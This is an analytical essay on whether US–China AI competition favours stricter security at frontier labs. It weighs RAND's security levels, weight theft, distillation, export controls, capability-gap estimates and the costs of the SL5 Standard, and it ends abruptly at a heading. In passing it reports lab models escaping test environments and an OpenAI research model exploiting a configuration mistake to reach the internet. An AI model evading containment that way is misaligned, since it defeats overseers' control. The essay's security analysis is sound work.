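# Whether US–China competition argues for or against stricter security at frontier AI labs

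## What frontier labs protect, and from whom

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are American examples, and DeepSeek is one of their Chinese competitors. The US government considers leadership in AI a national security interest, and since 2022 it has tried to slow China's progress by restricting the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. People cite this rivalry both for and against stricter security at the American labs. Some argue that strict security would slow the labs down and let China pass them. Others argue that the labs have little lead if Chinese spies can steal whatever they build. Judging between these arguments requires knowing what a lab has that is worth stealing, who might try to steal it, and what the lab would have to change to stop them.

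### What a thief would take

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*. Training sets those numbers, and it takes more *compute*, the processing power of AI chips, than all but a few companies can afford. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who copies the file avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the file itself, and can also remove any safety training the lab did.

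Frontier model weights run to terabytes, so a lab can hope to notice if someone copies them out. Most employees who use a model do not need to read its weights, so the lab can keep them on a few servers and let employees use the model through software that makes copying hard. Neither protection applies to an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

*Algorithmic insights* are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's 2024 work, gives as examples new model designs, methods for cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and ways to run it cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models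 about every eight months.

Some insights are whole training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. Experts at the researchers' workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design Google researchers published in 2017 that underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Insights are also in code, documents, chat messages, on screens and in the memories of everyone who works with them, so a lab cannot keep them all on one guarded server.

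Stolen weights give a thief a working model the same day, but only that one model. To use a stolen insight, the thief needs compute, data and good engineers, but the insight can then improve every model the thief trains until better methods replace it.

A lab's third exposed asset is the text that its models write for paying customers. Another developer can collect this text and train its own model on it, which is called *distillation*. It becomes *adversarial* distillation when the developer breaks the owner's terms and evades the owner's blocks. The lab can't lock this text away because it sells it. The *Threat Model* for a 2026 standard on securing AI labs lists outputs among the critical assets, along with the models and the research. According to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), a bill in Congress would have NIST, the federal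 standards agency, help companies counter adversarial distillation campaigns by China and other adversaries.

### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

Whether a lab is secure depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave the field a common scale for measuring security against different attackers. It defines five *operational capacities* (OC1 to OC5), which describe the resources behind a single operation, and matches each to a *security level* (SL1 to SL5) that should stop an operation of that capacity.

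| Attack | Rough resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Answering level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
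| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states | SL5 |

The third row includes insiders, so a lab at SL2 lacks adequate protection against a dishonest employee, and RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The fourth row matters most for China. OC4 operations are routine for a leading state, which can run more than 100 a year, and SL3 is not designed to stop any of them. SL5 becomes relevant only when a government makes a particular lab one of its few top targets. RAND was also more cautious about SL5 than about the other levels. It wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers,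 but that one at SL5 "could plausibly" do so.

The 2026 report extended the scale to insights. A lab can aim for different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights, and the choice greatly affects how much its staff will feel the security measures.

### What changes at work

A researcher would barely notice SL2. Weights stay on servers rather than laptops. People log in with hardware keys, the company manages their phones, and outside testers occasionally try to break in. Teams informally limit sensitive results to those who need them. This is ordinary good practice in industry, and much of it costs little.

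At SL3, the lab starts planning for theft by its own staff. Fewer people can access the weights, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one of them. On the research side, staff can no longer work on their own devices or use removable drives. Controls limit what they can paste or capture on screen, and software monitors for unusual behavior. Documents carry sensitivity labels, and research projects become formal compartments with access lists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the friction to become noticeable at this level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) places frontier labs roughly here today.

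SL4 covers employees' private lives as well as their work. Employees report their relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, submit publications and social media for review, and are screened when they leave secure rooms. They take compulsory vacations, partly so that anything odd they were hiding can come to light while they are away. Work on sensitive insights happens on networks with no internet connection, and AI coding assistants that run on outside servers are prohibited. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so a thief with full access would still need a long time to copy them out.

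SL5 prohibits remote work on protected insights, and the benchmark includes on-site housing. Nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, which makes it harder for researchers to combine ideas from several areas, as they often need to. Weights, except for the copies that serve customers, are kept on a completely isolated network, and engineers may not connect an outside device to it even to fix a serious failure. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not be achieved at the time and that labs would probably need the national security community's help to reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

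The experts RAND interviewed agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which some experts wanted and others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thought copy-resistant software could ease much of this conflict by letting people use the weights without being able to take them.

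That remedy works much less well for insights, because researchers have to understand them to use them. In the 2026 study, experts generally did not dispute that protecting insights requires strong security, or that such security is highly disruptive. They disagreed about whether a given lab's secrets are worth that much disruption.

### Why chips come into it

*Export controls* are US rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. According to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has issued several rounds of them since 2022. The 2023 round targeted China's ability to make high-end chips as well as to buy them. Some of the rules have since loosened. Under the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials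 consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, up to half the volume that the seller ships to American customers. They still presume refusal for stronger chips. In November 2026 the government also acted against a loophole, the renting of chips in third countries. Overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

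Chip controls affect the value of theft because developers need chips both to train a model and to run it. A Chinese developer short of compute could use stolen weights to skip the training run, or stolen insights to get more out of the chips it has. But the same shortage limits how many copies of a stolen model it could run. How much security adds to the chip controls depends on the balance between these effects.

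The government has also tried to put AI models under export controls. A January 2025 rule covered closed model weights (those the developer keeps private) as well as chips (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Four months later the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and stop enforcing it in the meantime (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Then on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The order lasted 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access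 to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### The two arguments

One argument against stricter security is that it slows research. People at a lab make progress by talking freely, reusing each other's code and running experiments the same afternoon, and each restriction makes this harder. The resulting loss of research speed is the *speed cost* of security. If American labs bear it and Chinese labs don't, the American lead shrinks. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force working to make SL5 possible, warned that the extreme compartmentalization of US government secret programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI labs.

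The opposing argument is that security is part of competing, because theft can erase a lead. A lab may spend billions of dollars and years of work getting ahead, and a rival can steal the result for the cost of a spying operation. Thiergart made this case in the same talk, arguing that labs that lose their weights give away very expensive intellectual property for free and lose control over who uses the model and for what.

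Both sides assume that staying ahead of China matters and disagree about whether security helps or hurts that effort. Someone who doubts the goal will find neither argument decisive. That doubt is reasonable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether it is better for insights to spread or to stay under control, and they leave the question open.

### What "stricter security" can mean

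People who call for stricter security may mean quite different things by it, and the speed argument is stronger against some meanings than others.

A lab can choose to spend more on security, and many already commit to some security measures in their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that protecting model weights is a common element. A lab that acts alone takes on costs its rivals don't, so it risks losing ground to American competitors as well as Chinese ones, though it can stop when the cost gets too high.

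The government can help labs with money, expertise or favors. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the top of the scale. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to labs that reach a given level, and having the intelligence agencies test their defenses. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Thiergart's group wants labs to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, without giving up productivity or national competitiveness. Such help at least partly offsets the time labs lose to stricter security, because someone else does some of the work.

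The law can also require stricter security by setting a *security floor*, a minimum level that every covered lab must meet. Some legal duties already exist. METR (2025) traces the contents of a model safety and security framework to California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and to the European Union's Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to adopting such a framework. Because a floor puts the same burden on all the American competitors, no lab falls behind the others by being the only careful one. A floor doesn't remove the disadvantage against Chinese developers, whom American law does not reach, so the complaint that stricter security hands China the lead applies most strongly to this approach.

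## What a lead over China consists of

The arguments for and against stricter security both depend on how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, which people usually state in months. The number means little until someone says what they are comparing. A country can lead in the best model on the market, the best unreleased model, compute, research speed, or how many people worldwide use its models. Lab security protects some of these leads much better than others.

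### Ahead in one thing, behind in another

In the summer of 2026 American companies had the strongest models overall, but the strongest model anyone could download was Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of such open-weight models, the best Chinese ones passed the best American ones in December 2024 and stayed ahead. A small lead in quality can bring a large lead in use, because people choosing an open model tend to pick the best one. Lower prices help too. Brookings describes users around the world, including in the US, moving to much cheaper Chinese models that come close to the frontier.

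The American side has far more compute than China. Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that the rest of the world has ten to twelve times China's access to AI chips and cloud computing. Schneider thinks this ratio matters more in the long run than the gap between the best models. Rivals can copy models and data, but what a country gains from AI depends on how much of it the country can run. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, likewise argues that compute will decide the contest now that American and Chinese models are close to parity. Compute is less decisive for adoption. Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, pointed out that an American cloud can serve a Chinese open-weight model, so China's chip shortage doesn't stop that model from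 taking customers from American labs.

Compute also affects research speed, because researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2026 that Chinese labs were too short of compute to truly reach the frontier. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out about a week later. Early assessments in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but below the newer Fable 5, so SemiAnalysis's claim narrowly held.

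### Counting the months

Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Andrew Lohn's 2026 testimony to a congressional commission on China. Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, mentioned the figure in passing and gave no method, but others who have measured the gap got fairly similar results.

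The most careful measurement comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with American models on nine sets of test problems in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted a formula from exam scoring, in which the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

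p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability. The fit places every model on one scale, where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds on the same task were more than ten times DeepSeek's. The American model closest to DeepSeek's level was GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

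On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag looked more like two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing any results and included two whose problems are not public, which makes it hard for a developer to train for them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% on one public mathematics contest, against GPT-5.5's 99%, but only 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

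Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a capability index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and has not shrunk steadily. Schneider recalls that after ChatGPT's release the gap was 18 months, then nine, then 12, and then about six.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares open-weight and closed models on cyberattack skills only. The best open models of 2026, both Chinese, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI puts the general gap between open and closed models at four months since January 2026. These figures are a rough guide to the gap between the US and China, since the best open models are Chinese, but some Chinese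 models are closed and some American ones are open.

Percentage gaps are harder to interpret because most test scores have a ceiling. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% by October. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes an argument that a cheap model and an expensive one must eventually converge on tests with a ceiling, because the expensive one gets near the ceiling first and then has almost no room to improve. The percentage gap can therefore shrink while the trailing side remains just as many months behind.

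### After GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese models reopened the question of whether the United States still leads in AI in mid-2026. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute reached the same conclusion in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

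Others thought the gap had narrowed but not closed. The newsletter Interconnects guessed that it had shrunk from between six and nine months to between three and five. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *On Kimi K3* that Axios had relied on a single ranking. Moonshot conceded in its announcement that K3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated the gap in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A week after the launch, the British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

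| Yardstick | Where Kimi K3 stood | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's ranking for front-end coding | First, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Axios |
| Artificial Analysis index, looking back | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind | scaling01 |
| Epoch AI's index, looking back | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind | scaling01 |
| Overall judgment | At least 4 months behind, probably 6 | thezvi |
| Epoch AI's index, looking forward | 8.6 to 11 months behind | scaling01 |
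| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | UK AISI and CAISI |

Part of the spread comes from how each index is built. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index is short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, where Chinese models are strongest. Epoch AI's index weights tests by difficulty, so it shows more of what the best American models can do that K3 can't.

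The rest comes from whether the analyst estimates how long ago the American frontier was where the Chinese one is now, or how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. Suppose the gap is eight points, with American models gaining 16 points a year and Chinese ones 12. Then China is six months behind looking back and eight months behind looking forward. The forward estimate by scaling01 was for matching Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. That estimate is shakier than the others because it extrapolates trends and relies on a converted score for Mythos. It is still the more relevant one for theft, because a country that steals a model doesn't have to spend that time catching up.

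*As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reported that by September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis' ranking, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Estimates made the week after a big Chinese release measure the gap when it is near its smallest.

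A lead can stay the same in months while the gap in capability changes, and thezvi remarked that "the months are denser now". By scaling01's figures, the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a six-month lead means handling tasks nearly three times as long, compared with 1.4 times as long if the doubling took a year.

The estimates matter for policy because a short lead makes any delay look dangerous. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, put the American lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. After K3 came out, Sacks called it "concerning" and argued for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Someone who thinks the lead is eight months might accept a security measure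 that delays a lab by two months, but someone who thinks it is six weeks will refuse.

### What the labs keep back

All these estimates compare models that outsiders could test, and the labs may have better ones. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it was announced. In July scaling01 suspected that American labs were holding back finished models because the rules on releasing systems with strong cyber capabilities were unclear. K3 fell in the rankings once the next American models came out, which fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it. American labs also test for safety more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thought could hide another month of their lead. By contrast, DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 as soon as it could, according to thezvi.

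For these reasons the gap between released models probably understates the American lead, but nobody outside the labs can say by how much. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that Chinese developers could well have very good private models too, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise.

The part of the lead that lies in unreleased models depends most on security. Chinese developers can distill an American model once it is released, but not while the lab keeps it to itself. Lohn told the commission that China has to steal Mythos to find out what it can do.

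### Two different races

Lohn also argued that China "appears to be competing in a different AI race." American companies want the most capable system whatever it costs, and hope to build AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. Chinese companies want wide adoption, so they give away models that are cheap to develop and good enough for many uses. This undercuts American prices and weakens the leverage the US would have as the world's main supplier of AI. Even large American companies use the Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to an AI lab. As evidence that Beijing cares less about the frontier than Washington does, Lohn noted that China's internet firewall blocks American AI services and that, as of April 2026, Chinese companies had not bought any of the advanced chips the US had recently agreed to sell them.

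If Lohn is right, secrecy protects less than its supporters suppose. A lab can guard its weights perfectly and still lose customers to a free model that is five months behind, because those customers don't need the best one. A Chinese developer who wants those customers also has less reason to steal the best model. The case against stricter security is also somewhat weaker, since a month's delay at an American lab would set it back in a race that its Chinese rivals are not mainly trying to win.

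Secrecy keeps its value where being the best matters, and Lohn's main example is cyberattack. Leading models have started to give an advantage there, and the companies that build them know of thousands of unfixed software vulnerabilities. Lohn therefore described China's incentives to steal as mixed. Lohn wants Congress to make public support for AI developers conditional on assurances that they can protect the technology.

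Kimi K3 does not fit the claim well. With 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), it was by far the largest open-weight model when it came out, and Moonshot advertised it as built for "frontier intelligence". According to thezvi, its price per token was only modestly below that of the leading American models, and Mallaby understood that it is not cheap per finished task. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits Lohn's description much better. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack cost $1.19 with that model, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American champions. There is no reason to expect all of the Chinese developers to have the same goals.

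Chinese companies may also be frugal because they have to be. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China's "very different path" in the context of American limits on the chips it can buy. A developer that builds cheap models because it lacks chips would probably aim higher with more compute or a stolen model, so secrecy matters a great deal in its case. I read K3's size as a sign that at least one company scales up when it can. Lohn's claim seems more accurate about the models Chinese companies sell than about those they would build if they had the choice.

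### What the lead is for

People also want the lead for different reasons. Some want it because being ahead brings profit, military strength or influence, so they see every month lost as a loss. Others want time to make AI safer before rivals have equally powerful systems. AISI, for example, describes the gap in cyber skills as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar models circulate without safeguards. This kind of lead is meant to be used, so a lab that takes two months of a six-month lead for safety work may consider them well used, even though it has only four months left.

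The value of a lead also depends on whether it grows by itself. If American and Chinese labs improve at the same pace, a six-month lead stays six months, and a theft can wipe out only those six months. *Automated AI research*, in which AI systems do most of the work of building better ones, could change this. The lab with the best model would then also do the best research, and would pull further ahead each month. Lohn lists such runaway advantages among the things American companies are racing for.

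The measurements don't settle whether this has begun. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 found Anthropic improving by 25 points a year, against 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot, and projected that Chinese models would not catch up. But OpenAI also improved by only 14 points a year, less than Z.ai, so the difference is partly between companies rather than countries. Applied to the Artificial Analysis index, the same method projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027. A lab that is somewhat behind can also get some of the same help. For example, K3 matched Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes experiments run faster on AI chips.

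If leads do compound, too much or too little security does more harm the earlier it happens. A month lost to security procedures would also slow a lab's later progress, and a stolen research model would speed up the thief's later progress.

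## The argument that security slows American labs

The case against strict security has four premises:

1. Strict security slows a lab's research.
2. When American labs slow down, the American lead shrinks.
3. Chinese labs do not pay the same cost.
4. A smaller lead is worse than a somewhat higher risk of theft.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. Several security specialists accept that strict security slows research but still support it, because they doubt one of the other premises or think the labs can reduce the slowdown.

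### Who makes the argument

The AI industry's public complaints are mostly about delay in general. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments, and lawmakers called for more caution. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could erode the country's leadership, according to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* (2026). Justin Boitano of the chipmaker Nvidia said the rest of the world would not slow down if the US did. Brad Medairy of Booz Allen, a government contractor, would prefer a global pause but thinks rival programs are moving too quickly. None of them was talking about locked-down servers, so their remarks support the idea that delay puts the US at a disadvantage but don't show how much delay security causes.

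Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a more specific reason in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. He argued that labs earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so every week of delay shortens that period. Ball was writing about government limits on releases, but security work that delays a release would have the same effect, leaving the lab less money for its next round of chips.

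Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, raises a different concern in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025). He thinks security burdens labs mainly by slowing people down, and much less through the money spent on it. If fewer employees can reach a model's weights, fewer can contribute to the project, and if a lab splits up its research, fewer people look at each problem. Employees already grumble about company phones and two-factor logins, and if security annoys them enough, they may join a nearby competitor or leave the country.

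Supporters of strict security concede much of this. In the 2025 conference talk that warned against extreme compartmentalization, Thiergart added that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that frontier engineers don't want to move to data centers in the desert. In an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, Nevo accepts that there are tradeoffs between speed and security. A staff member at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, went further in *implications of the ai security gap* (2025), a personal essay arguing that many people in AI strongly underestimate how much strict security would slow research. The same essay calls the slowdown "a minimal price to pay" for developers of technology that could cause extreme harm. There is little dispute, then, that strict security slows labs down, but there is disagreement about how much it does so and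 whether a lab has to accept the slowdown now.

### What the SL5 Standard would change

The SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as a first draft in March 2026, is specific enough to help show how security could slow a lab. It covers only the measures that need years of preparation, and it lists several unresolved questions. Its design places sealed areas called Weight Enclaves inside a research network. These enclaves hold the most sensitive models and every system that reads their weights directly, including those used to train the models, run them or study their inner workings.

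The research network has no connection to any outside network, so researchers lose the web and outside software services. New data waits in a separate staging area while software checks it for planted content that could corrupt a model, and people review whatever the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to detect such content reliably. A lab also could not sell the public access to a model it kept on the network. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to matter mainly for a lab close to fully automating its research, which would gain more from using its best model than from selling it. That answers Ball's worry for such a lab, but not for one that still pays for its chips by selling access to its best model.

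Each enclave has to fit in one physical facility. Researchers can still work far from the data center, in San Francisco for example, because the outer network can include offices connected by encrypted lines. But those offices have to follow the same building rules as the data center, which allow almost no windows, ban wireless devices, cameras and video calls, and require double doors that control entry.

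A physical cap limits how much data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues leave its size open. As a rough example, if the weights take up two terabytes and the lab wants a thief to need a full year to copy them, the cap is about 63 kilobytes per second. That is plenty for people reading results, but 300 AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each would nearly use it up, since it allows only about 16,000 tokens per second. The draft suggests ways to send less data, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, or sending out only experiment plans for weaker models to carry out.

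The cap hurts training most. Labs that spread a training run over several data centers have to synchronize their copies of the model by exchanging updates, which can be as large as the model's weights. At 63 kilobytes per second, one exchange of that size would take a year. The alternative is to carry encrypted drives between sites. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example, a type of training in which the sites synchronize once a day, but concede that training across sites may be infeasible under the cap. In that case, a lab that needs chips in several places for its largest run would have to build one enormous site or train a smaller model.

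Inside the enclaves, only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed can run, and nobody may write and run code interactively. A researcher studying a model's inner workings could no longer spend an afternoon repeatedly changing a line, running the code and looking at the result. On the outer network, researchers can try out code that has not passed full review, and AI systems can run their own experiments on machines with few privileges. Lower-risk models can also stay outside the enclaves, so the enclave rules mostly slow work on the best models.

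Vetting has five tiers. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the government's clearance form, and people in the top two tiers and their references also go through interviews. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Only people in the highest tier may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Taken literally, these rules would require the lab either to put most of its researchers through the highest tier or to escort them all day, because every access point to the outer network is in a secure area. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private vetting can catch a determined state's spies, or how to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard. Brundage considers clearances for everyone unworkable because the labs depend on so many non-citizens.

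The chips also need to keep weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor and block access even from the computer they are plugged into, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully do. Chipmakers have to add these features before they finalize a chip's design, so labs have to request them years ahead. Once the features exist, researchers would hardly notice them.

| Measure | Main cost | Can it wait? |
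|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Money | No, chipmakers need years |
| Shielded buildings and server racks | Money | No, construction takes years |
| Vetting and escorts | Time, for hiring and daily access | The vetting system can't, the escort rules can |
| No outside connections | Time, and sales of the protected models | Yes, if the lab has copies of its tools ready inside |
| Cap on outgoing data | Time, and possibly training across sites | The limit can, the equipment and site plans can't |
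| Signed code only | Time | The rule can, the testing system can't |

Most measures that a lab has to start early cost money, and most of those that slow researchers down are rules that it can leave switched off. Vetting is the main exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes improvements that labs could make fairly quickly with a coordinated effort from securing facilities and the hardware supply, which would probably take years.

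### Nobody has measured the speed cost

No lab or outside researcher has published a measurement of how much strict security slows research. The closest thing to an estimate is a hypothetical from Brundage, who wrote that a company could not tolerate a measure that slowed its research or product work by, say, half. Brundage thinks most single measures slow work much less than that, but that adopting all of them at once would be quite disruptive.

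The Apollo essay predicts a slowdown of "a lot" and lists reasons without estimating their total effect. Researchers would wait for approval to run experiments, use tools and unlock their machines after false alarms. They could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and would see fewer of other teams' results. They could not freely use the newest models to speed up their work. Safety research might suffer more, because much of it consists of testing how the most capable available model reacts. These are guesses from someone who knows the work, and they are a better guide to where researchers would lose time than to how much they would lose.

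OpenAI provided the first real cases of security slowing an American lab in 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release while it hardened its research systems and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 2, a research model used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models and resumed on October 1, after barring internet access for frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026) reported. OpenAI was guarding against its own models more than against Chinese spies, but Thiergart and colleagues note that the defenses largely overlap.

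These pauses show how much time labs lose putting security measures in place, but not how much the measures slow them down afterward. A lab that pauses for two weeks loses that time once, but a permanent 10% slowdown would lose it more than a month every year. OpenAI now trains its best models without internet access, one of the main SL5 measures, and has not published how much this slows its work.

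The American lead didn't visibly shrink, and by late November Chinese models were reportedly at risk of falling further behind. This is weak evidence that security does little to slow American labs, since Anthropic, Google and others kept working while OpenAI paused. It does show that one American lab can stop for a few weeks without the country losing its lead.

### Is the cost small beside a training budget?

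Much of the cost of security is fixed. Guards, background checks and encryption equipment cost about the same whether a lab trains a $1 billion model or a $50 billion one, so their share of the budget falls as models get more expensive. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument about safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He estimated that two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities have yearly budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. If a lab had to spend $25 million on such testing and the next big training run cost $25 billion to $75 billion, testing would add around 0.1% to the cost. Lab employees told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1%. Allowing up to 2% for future rules, he calculated that American labs, with ten times China's compute, could still train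 a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best.

The calculation works only where the cost of security is financial, and even there it has limits. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centers to cost tens of billions of dollars, about as much as the entire training run Alexander considers. A lab could spread that over many runs, and Nevo wants the government to own the buildings, but the cost would still be more than 1%.

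Alexander's compute comparison does not apply to the larger part of the burden of security, which is researchers' time. Alexander treats a tenfold compute advantage as worth one to two years of lead, so 2% of compute is worth three to seven days. A lab that works 10% slower for a year loses 1.2 months, equivalent to a tenfold compute advantage falling to between 7.9 and 8.9 times. The 1% that Alexander's contacts suggested did include delay, but only from running some tests before a release, not from security that changes how everyone works all year.

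Alexander's method is still useful for comparing security with other policies. Alexander cites an Institute for Progress estimate that selling China one of the chips under discussion in 2025 could cut the American compute advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about two. By Alexander's conversion of compute into months, falling from ten times to two would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. Even Brundage's hypothetical 50% slowdown would shorten it by only six months if it lasted a year. Someone who opposes strict security because of China but supports large chip sales to China is worrying about the smaller loss. The conversion is rough, and a slowdown that lasted several years would change the comparison.

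### When chips set the pace

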